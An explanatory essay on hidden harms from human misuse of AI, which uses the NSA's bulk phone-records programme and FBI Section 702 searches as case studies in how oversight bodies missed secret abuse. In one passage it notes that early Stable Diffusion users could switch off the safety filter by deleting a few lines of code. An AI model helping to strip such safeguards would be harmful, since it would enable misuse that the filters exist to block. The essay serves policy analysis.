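# Hidden harms from the misuse of AI and the limits of oversight

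## What makes a harm hidden, and why it might need different oversight

Misuse of AI is the deliberate use of an AI system, by a person or an organisation, in a way that wrongs others. Much of it is easy to see, as when a scammer clones a voice to talk a pensioner out of her savings and she finds the money gone. Other misuse leaves its victims nothing to notice, as when someone secretly searches their messages, breaks the encryption on their files, or shifts a price against them by a fraction of a cent. A hidden harm is one that its victims and the public cannot readily perceive or trace to its cause. An overt harm has effects that are plain to victims or bystanders, even if nobody knows who caused them. Most oversight of AI developed around harms that somebody reports, and people disagree about whether hidden harms need a different kind of oversight.

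Consider two people with the same language model, an AI system that reads and writes text. One uses it to write thousands of advertisements for a fake investment fund. The other works for an agency or a company that stores other people's messages. This person feeds the whole archive to the model and asks which of the writers are in debt, or ill, or critical of the boss. (Real archives of this sort exist. Section 702, a US law of 2008, allows warrantless collection of foreigners' communications abroad, and the collection sweeps in Americans' messages too.)

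The fraud will produce complaints. The FBI's complaint centre received over a million reports of suspected cybercrime in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that more than 22,000 of them mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. The bureau said the AI figures could be too low, as one would expect, since victims may never learn that a machine wrote the messages. The harm is still overt, because they see the missing money. The search of the archive will produce no complaints, because every message still arrives unaltered. Reading a million messages once took a roomful of people, any of whom might have revealed the search, but one person with a model can now do it alone.

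### Three questions

Hiddenness is a matter of degree, and it helps to ask three things about any particular harm.

A harm can be hidden from its victim. A borrower whose interest rate is a hundredth of a percentage point too high pays an extra $20 a year on a $200,000 loan and will not notice. Sometimes the victim notices the effect but not the cause, as when a job applicant knows they were rejected but knows nothing about the data behind the decision.

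Hidden harms differ in whether an outsider can infer them from data. Interest rates and prices are public, so a statistician who has never met a victim of rate rigging may spot a pattern that honest trading would not produce. Searching an archive of messages leaves no such pattern, because reading a message changes nothing that an outsider can measure.

Whether a harm stays hidden depends partly on whether a record exists and who holds it. With a log of every query put to the archive, an investigator could establish within minutes whether misuse occurred, but the organisation that ran the queries usually keeps the log. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) makes the same point about AI developers: when incident reports stay inside the company, outsiders can neither analyse them nor hold the company to account. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, the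 only record may be on the wrongdoer's computer.

A small case from 2019 shows how misuse of AI can stay hidden. When the US state of Idaho asked the public for comments on its Medicaid programme, a Harvard student submitted 1,001 comments written by GPT-2, an early language model. Officials took them seriously and learned the truth only because the student told them, according to *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023). Until then, the victims had noticed nothing, no outsider had spotted a pattern, and only the student certainly knew. The disclosure gave officials an incident to respond to, and the US government's portal for comments on federal rules later added tests to keep out automated submissions, partly in response.

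### Governance that waits for somebody to notice

Much of AI governance starts with a known incident, as the Idaho correction did. A lawsuit needs a claimant who knows of an injury. Developers who correct a model after release learn what to fix largely from users and reporters. Public incident databases, which researchers and regulators use to see where AI does damage, draw mainly on news stories. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the route into such a database as a funnel. Someone must detect the harm and recognise AI as the cause. A record must exist, survive and reach a person who reports it. The database must then pick up the report and check that it fits the definition of an incident. Some harms are lost at each stage, and the losses compound. The paper gives the example of a credit-scoring model that penalises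 certain postcodes in a country where few journalists write in English. The operator eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern.

Researchers who use AI incident databases acknowledge that the databases miss some harms. The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit archive, had more than 1,200 incidents by October 2025, but Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, warns that it over-represents incidents that attract attention. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examined 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that slow harms such as growing dependency or subtle persuasion rarely produce a reportable event. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 incidents with the risks that US-listed companies disclose to investors. When a company's filings omitted the relevant risk, the researchers could not tell whether the incident had cost the company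 nothing or the company had kept the cost quiet, because hidden and absent harms look the same in this kind of data.

Mengesha and colleagues counted conversations in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. Their count gives a sense of the possible scale, though it concerns a malfunction and not misuse. They found two such conversations in the database for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. The 2025 range came from only twelve entries, six of which were individual cases. Others were composite accounts, including a statement by OpenAI about numbers of its own users. Much of what outsiders can learn about such private harm depends on what the company holding the records chooses to publish.

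Mandatory reporting has so far filled little of the gap. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the riskiest systems to report "serious incidents", a term that Mengesha and colleagues consider too narrowly defined. California's SB 53 and, from 2027, New York's RAISE Act apply to a handful of leading developers and cover only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control over a model. Neither state law requires the reports to be published. An official quietly searching an archive they are entitled to open would hardly fit any of these laws' categories.

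Ordinary law enforcement also depends on victims, and for a sensible reason. In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1974), the economist George Stigler describes a division of labour in which citizens protect themselves against minor offences, or at least detect them, while the state concentrates on grave ones. This saves a great deal of money, but it breaks down when citizens cannot do their part.

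### The arithmetic of deterrence

The law does not have to catch every offender if the prospect of punishment puts most of them off. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, gave the standard account of when it does. Becker assumed that people offend when the expected benefit exceeds what they could get by spending their time otherwise. Write Y for the gain from the offence, f for the penalty expressed in money, p for the probability of being caught and convicted, and U for the satisfaction a person draws from a sum of money. The expected value of offending is then

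p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y).

For someone indifferent to risk, who values a sum of money at its face amount, this reduces to Y − p × f. If the alternative is to gain nothing, the offence stops paying when

p × f > Y,

that is, when the probability of being caught times the penalty exceeds the gain. In Stigler's example, a one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine deters like a certain loss of $100. Becker counted satisfactions other than money in Y, so the condition also covers an official who wants information and not profit.

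Suppose, using invented figures, that the fraud and the archive search are each worth $50,000 to the person who commits them. The fraud leaves angry victims, and the chance of conviction is one in four, so any penalty above $200,000 deters it. The search's victims don't know they were harmed, and the chance of conviction is one in 2,000. A $200,000 penalty for the search is then an expected cost of $100 against a gain of $50,000. Deterring the search by penalty alone would require one above $100 million.

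In the simplest version of Becker's model, if offenders are indifferent to risk, society does best with a tiny probability of capture (p) and an enormous fine (f), because investigators cost money and a high fine costs almost nothing. Eighteenth-century English criminal law came fairly close to this, with savage sentences and a poor chance of capture.

But raising f can lower p further because, as Becker noted, judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very high. Raising a fine also stops adding deterrence once the fine exceeds what the offender can pay, since nobody can pay $100 million out of an estate of $1 million. Stigler added that penalties should be proportionate to the offense, because a thief who would lose a hand for taking five dollars may as well take $5,000. Similarly, if reading one person's messages carried a ruinous penalty, there would be no further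 penalty to discourage reading everyone's.

Research on crime finds that the chance of being caught deters offenders far more than the severity of the punishment, according to *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016) from NIJ, the research arm of the US Justice Department. Nagin's *Deterrence* attributes this effect to the certainty of being apprehended, as distinct from the consequences that follow. These findings come mostly from ordinary crime and prison terms, and may not fully apply to organisations. NIJ says severity is a weak deterrent partly because offenders know little about the sanctions, but a bank or an intelligence agency employs lawyers who know them exactly. Heavier penalties might therefore deter organisations more than burglars, though they would still have to be multiplied by p, the chance of being caught.

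Repetition can make an offender more likely to be caught. Stigler pointed out that if each offence carries a probability p of conviction, someone who offends n times has a 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ chance of being convicted at least once. At one in 2,000 per search, a person who makes 2,000 searches has about a 63 per cent chance of getting caught. But the detection lag, which is the time between the start of a harm and its discovery by someone able to stop it, would be long. The calculation also assumes that each search carries a separate risk. If the organisation keeps no log, making more searches does not make the person more likely to be caught.

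### Restricting the capability instead

When punishment is unlikely, the alternative is to prevent the misuse, and Anderljung and Hazell set out when that is justified. They treat misuse as a chain in which somebody obtains a capability, its use does harm, and society responds. A developer can act at the start of the chain by training a dangerous ability out of a model, filtering requests or vetting customers. Platforms can limit the damage by labelling or removing fakes, and courts can punish afterwards. Societies mostly prefer the later steps because by then they know more. A question about breaking into a network may come from a thief or from an engineer testing her employer's defences, and the model's developer often cannot tell which.

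Restrictions therefore affect honest users too, and Anderljung and Hazell propose a way to weigh the harm prevented against the value lost. One ratio compares the total harm of the misuses with the total value of the legitimate uses. Another measures how precisely the restriction targets misuse. It is how many times more likely the restriction is to catch a misuse than a legitimate use, multiplied by how many times more strongly it affects the misuses it catches than the legitimate uses it catches. If the product of the two ratios is above 1, the restriction prevents more harm than the value it destroys. They mention an OpenAI tool for detecting AI-written text that caught 26 per cent of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of human-written text, a ratio of about 2.9. If the misuses did half as much harm as the legitimate uses did good, and the tool affected those it flagged equally,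 the product would be about 1.4.

The calculation is hard to apply to hidden misuse because it requires the number of misuses. If that number is set to zero because nobody has reported any, doing nothing comes out as the best option. Methods for estimating undetected wrongdoing exist, but they need their own data.

Anderljung and Hazell conclude that restricting a capability is warranted when measures later in the chain are not enough, the harm is large and a well-aimed restriction is available. Hidden harms tend to meet the first condition almost by definition, since nobody can respond to a harm that hasn't been found. For many of them, though, no well-aimed restriction is available. Lawyers and historians want models to sift large archives, and a filter that stopped an official from using a model to pry would stop them as well. A milder measure, which Anderljung and Hazell also favour,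 is to leave the use unrestricted but make a later response possible, for instance by keeping logs that tie outputs to users. This works only while people reach the model through the developer's servers. Users could run the image generator Stable Diffusion themselves, and in early versions they could switch off the safety filter by deleting a few lines of code.

It also matters who the misuser is. Some misuse comes from people who would not be dangerous without AI, such as a terrorist group that could never have designed a pathogen unaided. Refusals, filters and customer checks are designed to stop this kind of misuse. Other misuse comes from people who already hold power and use AI to gain more, such as a government that watches its critics or the head of an AI company who uses the company's best model for private ends. They have authority to use the system, and they may also control the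 filter and the log. Safeguards can still help here. A chief executive whose model refuses to help with a seizure of power would need a version without the refusals, and the company can set procedures for access to that version. Refusals do much less against routine abuse, such as a little more surveillance of dissidents each year. Powerful misusers need not act in secret, but when they do, they usually hold the records of what they did.

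### Separate oversight, or better enforcement

Three main methods make discovery more likely without waiting for a victim to come forward. Detection means finding misuse from the traces it leaves, such as usage logs, prices or network traffic. An audit is a check of an organisation's records or systems against a rule, done by someone other than the person being checked. Whistleblowing means an insider reports wrongdoing to a superior, a regulator, a legislature or the press. A whistleblower may be the only source when records are missing or falsified.

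Those who want separate oversight for hidden harms argue that a body that relies on complaints will never receive any. They want the law to require organisations to keep records of sensitive uses and let an independent body inspect them continuously, without needing a suspicion first. Hoffmann's recommendation for AI in defence and law enforcement goes part of the way. It calls for independent bodies with authority to investigate and audit when somebody breaks the rules or seems to have done so, but when a harm is hidden, there may never be a known or suspected breach to prompt an investigation.

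The opposing view is that unlawful interception, fraud and market manipulation are already crimes, whatever tool the offender used, and that the remedy for a low p is more investigators and better-protected witnesses. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) partly supports this view. It argues that models get harder to control as training gets cheaper and more developers appear, so societies must also rely on measures further downstream, including credible threats of punishment. The stronger objection concerns privacy, because finding hidden misuse among a model's users means searching the messages of all of them. Suppose 100 of a million users are misusing a model, and a detector catches 90 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of everyone else. It flags 90 guilty people and 9,999 innocent ones. Stigler also warned that an agency could easily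 catch most of the guilty if nobody minded how many innocent people it charged.

The privacy objection is strongest against monitoring the public. It is weaker against auditing officials who search an archive of messages, because they make far fewer queries than there are messages and they act with delegated authority. However, a log of their queries can expose the people named in them. The case for relying on existing law is strongest where a record exists and a court can obtain it. More prosecutors will not help much where the suspect decides whether to keep the record and who may see it.

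## The NSA's bulk collection of phone records and the overseers who missed it

From October 2001 until November 2015, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government, collected records of most Americans' phone calls. Their phones worked as usual, and the agency held nearly all the evidence of what its analysts did with the data. The programme used ordinary database software, not AI, but it is one of the best-documented cases of officials searching a secret archive of other people's communications. A special court, committees of Congress and several inspectors general knew about the programme for years, but it ended only after a leak.

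### The scandals behind modern oversight

Those overseers had been given their powers largely because of earlier abuses. Between 1956 and 1971 the FBI ran COINTELPRO, secret operations to disrupt political groups it considered subversive. Agents planted informers, forged letters and in 1964 sent Martin Luther King an anonymous note that he understood as urging him to kill himself. The victims of another program, Project SHAMROCK, saw no sign of it. From 1945 to 1975 the main US telegraph companies gave the NSA and its predecessors copies of international telegrams, and near the end analysts were reviewing about 150,000 a month.

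Antiwar activists exposed COINTELPRO by breaking into an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, in March 1971 and mailing its files to newspapers. One page contained the unexplained word "COINTELPRO", and Carl Stern, a television reporter, sued the government until it released documents that explained the term. SHAMROCK came to light only in 1975, after thirty years, when congressional investigators began asking the NSA about its past.

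Some of those investigators worked for the Church Committee, which the Senate created that year under Frank Church after press reports of CIA spying inside the United States. The Senate set up a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and the House followed in 1977. The Church Committee's findings also prompted the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978, according to *American Civil Liberties Union v. Clapper* (2015), a ruling by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York. Until then, presidents had ordered national security wiretaps on their own authority. The act required the government to seek approval from a new Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, or FISA Court, whose judges sit in secret and usually hear only the government's side. Because the public could not watch the intelligence agencies, oversight was left to judges and a few dozen legislators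 with access to secrets.

### What the NSA collected and how analysts searched it

The fullest account of the phone records programme is the *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent executive branch agency that reviews counterterrorism measures. Every day, certain phone companies sent the NSA nearly all their call records, which showed the numbers involved and the time and length of each call. Most of the calls were between people inside the United States. The records didn't include names or what was said, but a number can easily be matched to a name. The Second Circuit pointed out that a single call to a hotline can suggest that the caller is a rape victim, has an addiction or is contemplating suicide.

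The NSA kept the records for five years. Before an analyst could search them for contacts of a "seed", usually a phone number, a designated official had to find "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that the seed was associated with terrorism. The official had to be able to point to facts supporting the suspicion, though fewer than a warrant requires. The software then returned every number in contact with the seed (the first hop), every number in contact with the first-hop numbers (the second hop) and every number in contact with the second-hop numbers (the third hop).

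The Board supposed that each number had 75 contacts who had not already turned up in the search. The first of the three hops would then reach 75 numbers, the second 75² = 5,625 and the third 75³ = 421,875. With 300 seeds in a year, roughly the total for 2012, the searches would take in more than 120 million numbers. The true total must have been smaller because real people share contacts, but the calculation shows how little a limit on seeds restricts the number of people whose records an analyst can see.

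From late 2012 the FISA Court let the NSA run these searches automatically and put the results in a separate database, the "corporate store". Analysts could search the store for any valid foreign intelligence purpose, using numbers that nobody had approved. The court required an auditable record of searches of the main archive but not of the store. An auditor who relied only on the required records could therefore have found that every search of the archive followed the rules, yet missed a great deal of prying in the store.

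### A secret reading of a public law

The collection began on President George W. Bush's order in October 2001, without a court's approval. The FISA Court became involved partly because of a leak. In December 2005 the *New York Times* revealed that the NSA was intercepting the contents of international calls and emails without warrants. The phone companies, which were also secretly supplying call records, grew nervous about their own position, and the government sought a court order that would compel them to cooperate.

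Section 215 of the Patriot Act, a law passed weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, became the legal basis for the bulk collection of phone records. It let the FBI obtain business records and other "tangible things" for terrorism investigations. In March 2006 Congress renewed it and added a requirement that the records be relevant to an authorised investigation. During the public debate, no one mentioned the plan to use the law to collect records of everyone's phone calls.

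Two months later the government asked the court for exactly that. It conceded that a substantial portion of the records would have nothing to do with terrorists. But it argued that the whole collection was relevant because it would include records of terrorists' calls, which analysts could find only by searching all of it. The court had accepted similar reasoning in a long 2004 opinion on data about internet messages.

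The Board found several gaps in the 2006 application. Section 215 provided for records to go to the FBI, but these would go to the NSA. The government wanted companies to hand over new records every day as they created them, but did not discuss whether the law allowed this. It also did not mention that another statute, the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, barred phone companies from giving customer records to the government except in listed circumstances, which did not include Section 215 orders. No opposing lawyer was present to raise any of this. Judge Malcolm Howard approved the application in a ten-page order without an opinion. No judge of the court wrote an opinion explaining the legal reasoning until August 2013, after more than seven years of renewals.

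### The FISA Court and the alert list

The FISA Court had the most power of all the overseers. It could refuse to renew the programme, which came up for approval about every 90 days, set conditions, or punish disobedience. However, it had no inspectors at the NSA, and it learned how the agency was applying the court's rules from the agency's own reports.

In January 2009 Justice Department lawyers attended an NSA briefing about the programme and discovered that those reports were wrong. The NSA had an "alert list" of phone numbers that interested its counterterrorism analysts. Each day its computers compared the incoming call records with the list and notified analysts of any match. The court's rules allowed such searches only for numbers that had met the suspicion standard. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order* (2009), issued by Judge Reggie Walton that March, states that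 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list, about 11 per cent, had approval on 15 January. The daily comparisons had been going on since the court first authorised the programme in May 2006.

In August 2006 the NSA told the court that the list held 3,980 numbers and that every foreign number on it had met the standard. An NSA lawyer had circulated a draft of the report and asked colleagues to make sure everything in it was "absolutely true". Nobody corrected it, and the NSA repeated much the same description in every later report up to December 2008. The government admitted in the Department of Justice's *Memorandum of the United States in Response to the Court's Order* (2009) that the descriptions were inaccurate. The NSA's director blamed a misunderstanding and added that no single person had fully understood the system's technical design.

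The agency offered the legal explanation that the court's restrictions covered only "archived" data, not records still on their way into the archive. Walton wrote that this "strains credulity", because the NSA decided when to archive a record and could therefore have chosen whether the restrictions applied.

In another violation, 31 analysts searched the records with 2,373 unapproved foreign numbers over five days in April 2008, without realising which database they were using. The NSA retrained them and changed its software, but two analysts then searched another 280 unapproved numbers between December 2008 and January 2009. In February 2009, a wider review revealed a second automated tool that had been making unapproved searches since 2006. Walton concluded that the NSA had broken the privacy rules so often that they had "never functioned effectively".

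Walton still let the collection continue, because the government insisted it was vital to national security. But until the agency regained his confidence, analysts would need the court's permission for each number they wanted to search, except where lives were in immediate danger. The restriction lasted about six months. He also asked for better evidence that the programme was worth having. The government had cited 275 intelligence reports and three preliminary FBI investigations, and he did not think that opening a preliminary investigation meant much by itself.

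The problem with the alert list took about 32 months to detect. The public waited much longer, because the government did not release Walton's order until 10 September 2013, according to *Order from the Foreign Intelligence Court* by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). The ACLU and another campaign group had sued for such documents under freedom of information law.

### Committees and inspectors general

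The White House briefed key members of Congress on the wider surveillance programme from its early days. FISA later required the Attorney General to send the intelligence and judiciary committees the FISA Court's significant decisions and a summary of the legal interpretations behind them. The committees could hold hearings, cut funding or rewrite the law, but their members could not tell voters what they had learned. In 2011 two senators on the intelligence committee, Ron Wyden and Mark Udall, warned that Americans would be stunned to learn how the government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act. They could not reveal the interpretation, and Congress renewed Section 215 of the Act that year without changing it.

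Other members of Congress knew less. Before the 2011 vote, the government sent Congress a classified paper explaining the programme, but the House Intelligence Committee did not share it with the rest of the House. At a public hearing in March 2013, Wyden asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no, "not wittingly". Wyden knew the answer was wrong but could not correct it in public without revealing classified information.

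Inspectors general, who investigate waste and misconduct inside government agencies, were closer to the work, but the NSA's own inspector general learned of the surveillance only in August 2002, about ten months after it began. A joint review in 2009 by the inspectors general of five agencies found that a temporary response to the attacks had become more permanent. The public version of their report did not reveal that the NSA was collecting phone records in bulk. An inspector general can recommend changes but cannot order an agency to make them, and cannot publish what the agency has classified. In the alert list affair, the NSA's inspector general was among the officials who had to explain themselves, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re production of tangible things from [redacted information]*.

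The Board later produced the most thorough public review, but it was no help before the leak. It had no members from January 2008 until August 2012, and its chairman took office a week before the first newspaper story.

### Plaintiffs who could not prove they were watched

Ordinary courts can rule against a secret programme only if somebody brings a case. In May 2006 *USA Today* reported that the NSA was gathering call records from three large phone companies. Two of the companies denied it, and the government did not confirm it. The writer Studs Terkel and others sued AT&T over the records in Illinois, and lost that July because state secrecy prevented them from proving that AT&T had handed over any of their records.

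The Supreme Court made this difficulty a general obstacle for plaintiffs. To sue in a US federal court, a plaintiff must have "standing", meaning a concrete injury, past or imminent, that the defendant caused and a ruling could remedy. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights researchers challenged Section 702, the 2008 law on warrantless collection abroad. They regularly spoke with the kind of foreigners the government was likely to target, and some had changed how they worked, for instance by avoiding certain calls and emails.

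The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the plaintiffs had no standing because their injury was not "certainly impending". Justice Samuel Alito wrote that the injury depended on five steps: the government would have to target the plaintiffs' foreign contacts, use Section 702 rather than another power, get the FISA Court's approval, succeed in intercepting the contacts' messages, and catch the plaintiffs' own among them. The plaintiffs could only speculate about each step. The court also rejected the precautions they had taken as grounds for standing, because otherwise anyone could gain standing by spending money out of fear.

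Alito objected that if the government told a judge in private whether it was listening, a terrorist could find out whether he was a target by filing a lawsuit, because even an unexplained decision to dismiss the case or let it proceed would reveal the answer. This is a serious problem, but it left the plaintiffs needing evidence that only the government had and did not have to produce.

Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, thought the interception was about as likely as most future events that common sense predicts. One plaintiff, the lawyer Scott McKay, had a client whose communications the government had already intercepted under earlier law, including some 10,000 phone calls and 20,000 emails. The government had every reason to keep listening to such conversations.

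The majority also pointed out that judges could review Section 702 in other ways. The FISA Court reviewed the surveillance procedures, companies could contest the orders they received, and the government had to notify defendants before using the evidence against them. These checks were more limited in practice. The Justice Department did not start giving defendants that notice until October 2013. In the phone records programme, secrecy orders bound the companies, and by August 2013 none had contested an order to hand over its records in bulk.

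### Insiders before and after Snowden

William Binney, a senior NSA mathematician, retired in October 2001. He believed that the agency was using tools he had helped build to spy on Americans, without the privacy protections he had designed. In 2002 he, two former colleagues and Diane Roark, a former House Intelligence Committee staff member, complained to the Defense Department's inspector general. They complained mainly about waste, saying that the NSA had rejected ThinThread, a cheap data analysis system that encrypted Americans' identities, in favour of an expensive one called Trailblazer. Thomas Drake, a senior NSA official, gave the investigators information from inside the agency.

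The inspector general's report largely supported the complaint about waste. It stayed secret until 2011, when the government released a heavily censored version. In 2007 the FBI raided the homes of Binney, Roark and the others as it looked for the source of the *New York Times* story. None of them was the source. Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer, later said he had telephoned the newspaper. The FBI searched his house too, but prosecutors never charged him.

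Drake had raised his concerns with his superiors, the NSA's lawyers and congressional staff, and then gave a reporter information that he said was unclassified. In 2010 prosecutors charged him with ten felonies, five of them under the Espionage Act. By the time the case collapsed the following year, he had lost his career. He pleaded guilty to misusing a computer, a misdemeanour. John Crane, a senior official in the inspector general's office, later alleged that colleagues had given Drake's name to the Justice Department. If Crane is right, staff at an official channel for complaints exposed someone who had used it.

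Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, knew about Drake's case. He has said he raised concerns internally, but the NSA said it could find only one email, in which he asked about legal authorities. As a contractor, he also lacked the protections that a 2012 presidential directive gave to intelligence employees. He copied many secret files and gave them to journalists. On 5 June 2013, the *Guardian* published a FISA Court order that required a Verizon company to hand over all its call records every day. Prosecutors charged Snowden under the Espionage Act that month, and he has lived in Russia since.

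The House Intelligence Committee argued in 2016 that most of the files Snowden took had nothing to do with Americans' privacy and that the leak had badly damaged national security. Even if both claims are true, the phone records order could still have been worth revealing. On the programme itself, Snowden succeeded in a day after the others had failed for a decade, largely because he had a document that the government could not plausibly deny.

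### The Board's findings and the defenders' case

In a January 2014 report, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board concluded that Section 215 did not authorise the programme, because the records had no connection to any specific investigation when the NSA collected them and the law let only the FBI obtain records. The board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years the programme had arguably helped to identify one unknown terrorism suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might well have found anyway. More often it duplicated leads the FBI already had or showed that a foreign plot had no American connection.

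The Board was much less critical about misuse. It saw no evidence of bad faith and attributed the violations to the programme's size and technical complexity. It worried about what a future government might do with the data, but had found nobody using the records to blackmail or harass anyone. If misuse means deliberate wrongdoing, the alert list looks more like serious negligence than misuse. But officials with worse motives could have used the same false reports to hide deliberate abuse.

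The programme's defenders could point out that the FISA Court approved the collection dozens of times, through many different judges, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse notes. Congress renewed the underlying law, and some of its members knew how the NSA was using it. The government itself reported the alert list to the court and shut the list down when it couldn't fix the software. Its later reports covered even trivial lapses, such as filing a document on a Monday instead of the previous Friday. Two of the Board's five members disagreed with its finding that the programme was illegal and its recommendation to end it.

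The self-reporting deserves credit, because without it the court might never have learned of the violations. But it began only after more than two years of daily breaches, during which the judges renewing the programme relied on a false description of it. The number of judges who approved the collection is also less reassuring than it seems, because none of them heard an opposing lawyer first, and for seven years none wrote an opinion that others could test. Former FISA Court judges told the Board that hearing opposing views would have helped them make better decisions about new programmes.

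### The 2015 ruling and the USA FREEDOM Act

The leaked order let the ACLU show that it had standing to sue, because the ACLU was a Verizon customer. It sued six days after the *Guardian* story. The government argued that nobody had shown an analyst had looked at the ACLU's records. The Second Circuit ruled that collecting the records was enough of an injury to sue, and added that the NSA's computers searched everyone's records each time they looked for a match.

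On 7 May 2015 the court ruled that Section 215 had never authorised the programme, which the FISA Court had by then renewed 41 times. The judges reasoned that records had to be relevant to an authorised investigation, but the government had not named one and was collecting the data in case a future inquiry needed it. The same argument would have justified gathering everyone's medical and financial records. Congress could allow such collection, they held, but it would have to say so plainly after a real debate. The court did not order an immediate halt, because Section 215 was about to expire and Congress was already debating what should replace it.

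Section 215 lapsed briefly on 1 June, according to the ACLU, and the next day President Obama signed the USA FREEDOM Act. The act banned bulk collection under Section 215 and left the call records with the phone companies. The NSA could now obtain only records within two hops of a number approved by the FISA Court. The old programme ended that November, fourteen years after it began.

Under the act, the court's judges must also normally appoint an outside lawyer when a case raises a new or significant question of law. The government must publish the court's significant opinions, or an unclassified summary if it cites national security. An outside lawyer in 2006 could have raised the points that the government's application left out. The problem with the alert list would have been harder to catch, since the outside lawyer would have read the same inaccurate reports as the judges. The act left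 in place warrantless collection under Section 702, including the FBI's power to search that data for Americans' messages.

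## FBI searches that the audits did not count

Under Section 702, US intelligence agencies target foreigners abroad, and American communications companies must hand over the messages those targets send and receive. There were an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The agencies may not target Americans, but they do collect messages between Americans and foreign targets. If an agency targets an engineer in Karachi, for example, it also collects the emails her cousin in Ohio sends her.

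In 2024 the FBI received the messages of about 3.67 per cent of the targets in this archive, all of them relevant to its own national security investigations. FBI staff can search these messages for a name, phone number, email address or other term. A search using a term that identifies an American is called a US person query. It requires no warrant, and the American would ordinarily never learn of it.

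A lawful query has to meet three conditions, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025). The person searching must be looking for foreign intelligence, have specific facts suggesting that the search will find some, and word the search so that it brings up little else. An analyst who looked up an ex-wife would break the first condition, and one who looked up every guest at an embassy party without reason to suspect any of them would break the second.

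### Protesters, donors and members of Congress

The main check on these searches is an audit by the National Security Division, a group of Justice Department lawyers outside the FBI who must report violations to the FISA Court. The lawyers found few problems for several years, but from about 2016 they found many, often caused by FBI staff misunderstanding the rules. Staff could run a long list of names as a "batch job" with a single justification, so one bad decision could produce thousands of improper searches. In 2018 the court ruled that the FBI's practice violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans against unreasonable searches.

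The FBI responded by making staff give a reason for each US person query, but let them pick it from a menu. The improper searches continued. In 2020 and 2021 staff searched, without adequate grounds, for people arrested during the protests of summer 2020, suspects in the Capitol riot of January 2021, members of Congress, and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Other violations were accidents. The software searched Section 702 data along with the FBI's other databases unless the user excluded it, and some users didn't know they were searching it.

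In 2021 the FBI reversed that default, so staff had to choose to include Section 702 data. It also required a lawyer's approval for large batch jobs and replaced the menu with a text box where staff had to write their reasons. The share of audited queries that failed the legal standard fell from about 9.4 per cent in 2021 to 3.1 per cent in 2022.

### How the reported total fell from millions to thousands

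For years the FBI resisted calls to publish the number of US person queries. In 2022 it disclosed that it had run up to 3.4 million the year before, according to Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*, an essay by critics of the searches. The reported total for 2023 was 57,094. Comparing the two figures directly is misleading because the FBI changed how it counted in between. It now leaves out repeats, so ten searches for the same email address count once.

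The intelligence agencies have recalculated the earlier totals using the new method, which makes a fairer comparison possible.

| Twelve months to November | US person queries, without repeats | What affects the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | Software included Section 702 data by default |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | Up to 3.4 million with repeats; one hacking investigation caused most of the rise |
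| 2022 | 119,383 | About 200,000 with repeats; first full year with the data excluded by default |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Lawyers' approval extended to all batch jobs in September |
| 2024 | 5,518 | Approval required for every query from April; some searches unrecorded |
| 2025 | 7,413 | Some searches unrecorded until early in the year |

Most of the fall therefore did not come from repeats. The largest drop followed the change of default, which stopped many searches from reaching Section 702 data. The government fact sheet *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers* puts the decline from 2022 to 2025 at 94 per cent, and those two totals do use the same method.

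The total rose by about 34 per cent in 2025. The FBI reported the increase in a letter to Congress but, according to The Record, did not explain it there. The last two totals also omit an unknown number of searches, which is a more serious problem.

### The 2024 reforms and the inspector general's review

In April 2024 Congress renewed Section 702 for two years in the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act. A proposal to require warrants for US person queries failed in the House by a single vote. The act instead turned many of the FBI's existing rules into law and added several new ones. It required FBI staff to get approval from a supervisor or a lawyer before every US person query, except in emergencies, and the FBI decided that only lawyers could approve them. Staff could no longer search solely for evidence of a crime, with narrow exceptions. The Justice Department had to audit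 every US person query within 180 days.

The act also ordered a review by the department's inspector general, who published it in October 2025. The inspector general's staff examined the first year under the new law, interviewed 26 people and read court opinions, audits and training materials. They relied on the National Security Division to judge individual queries. The division's lawyers had no access of their own to the FBI's search systems, so they relied on logs that the FBI sent them every week.

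The Division checked about 9,089 queries that the FBI had labelled as US person queries and found that 127 broke the rules, so 98.6 per cent complied. The number of queries is higher than the published total for 2024 because it includes repeats and covers different months. Of the 127, 68 failed the legal standard, and 37 of those were typing errors. A misspelt name counts as a violation because the analyst has no reason to search for whoever it belongs to. In 18 cases the analyst did not have enough facts to justify the search. Another 49 queries met the standard but lacked a lawyer's approval, almost half of them in the first two months of the new rule.

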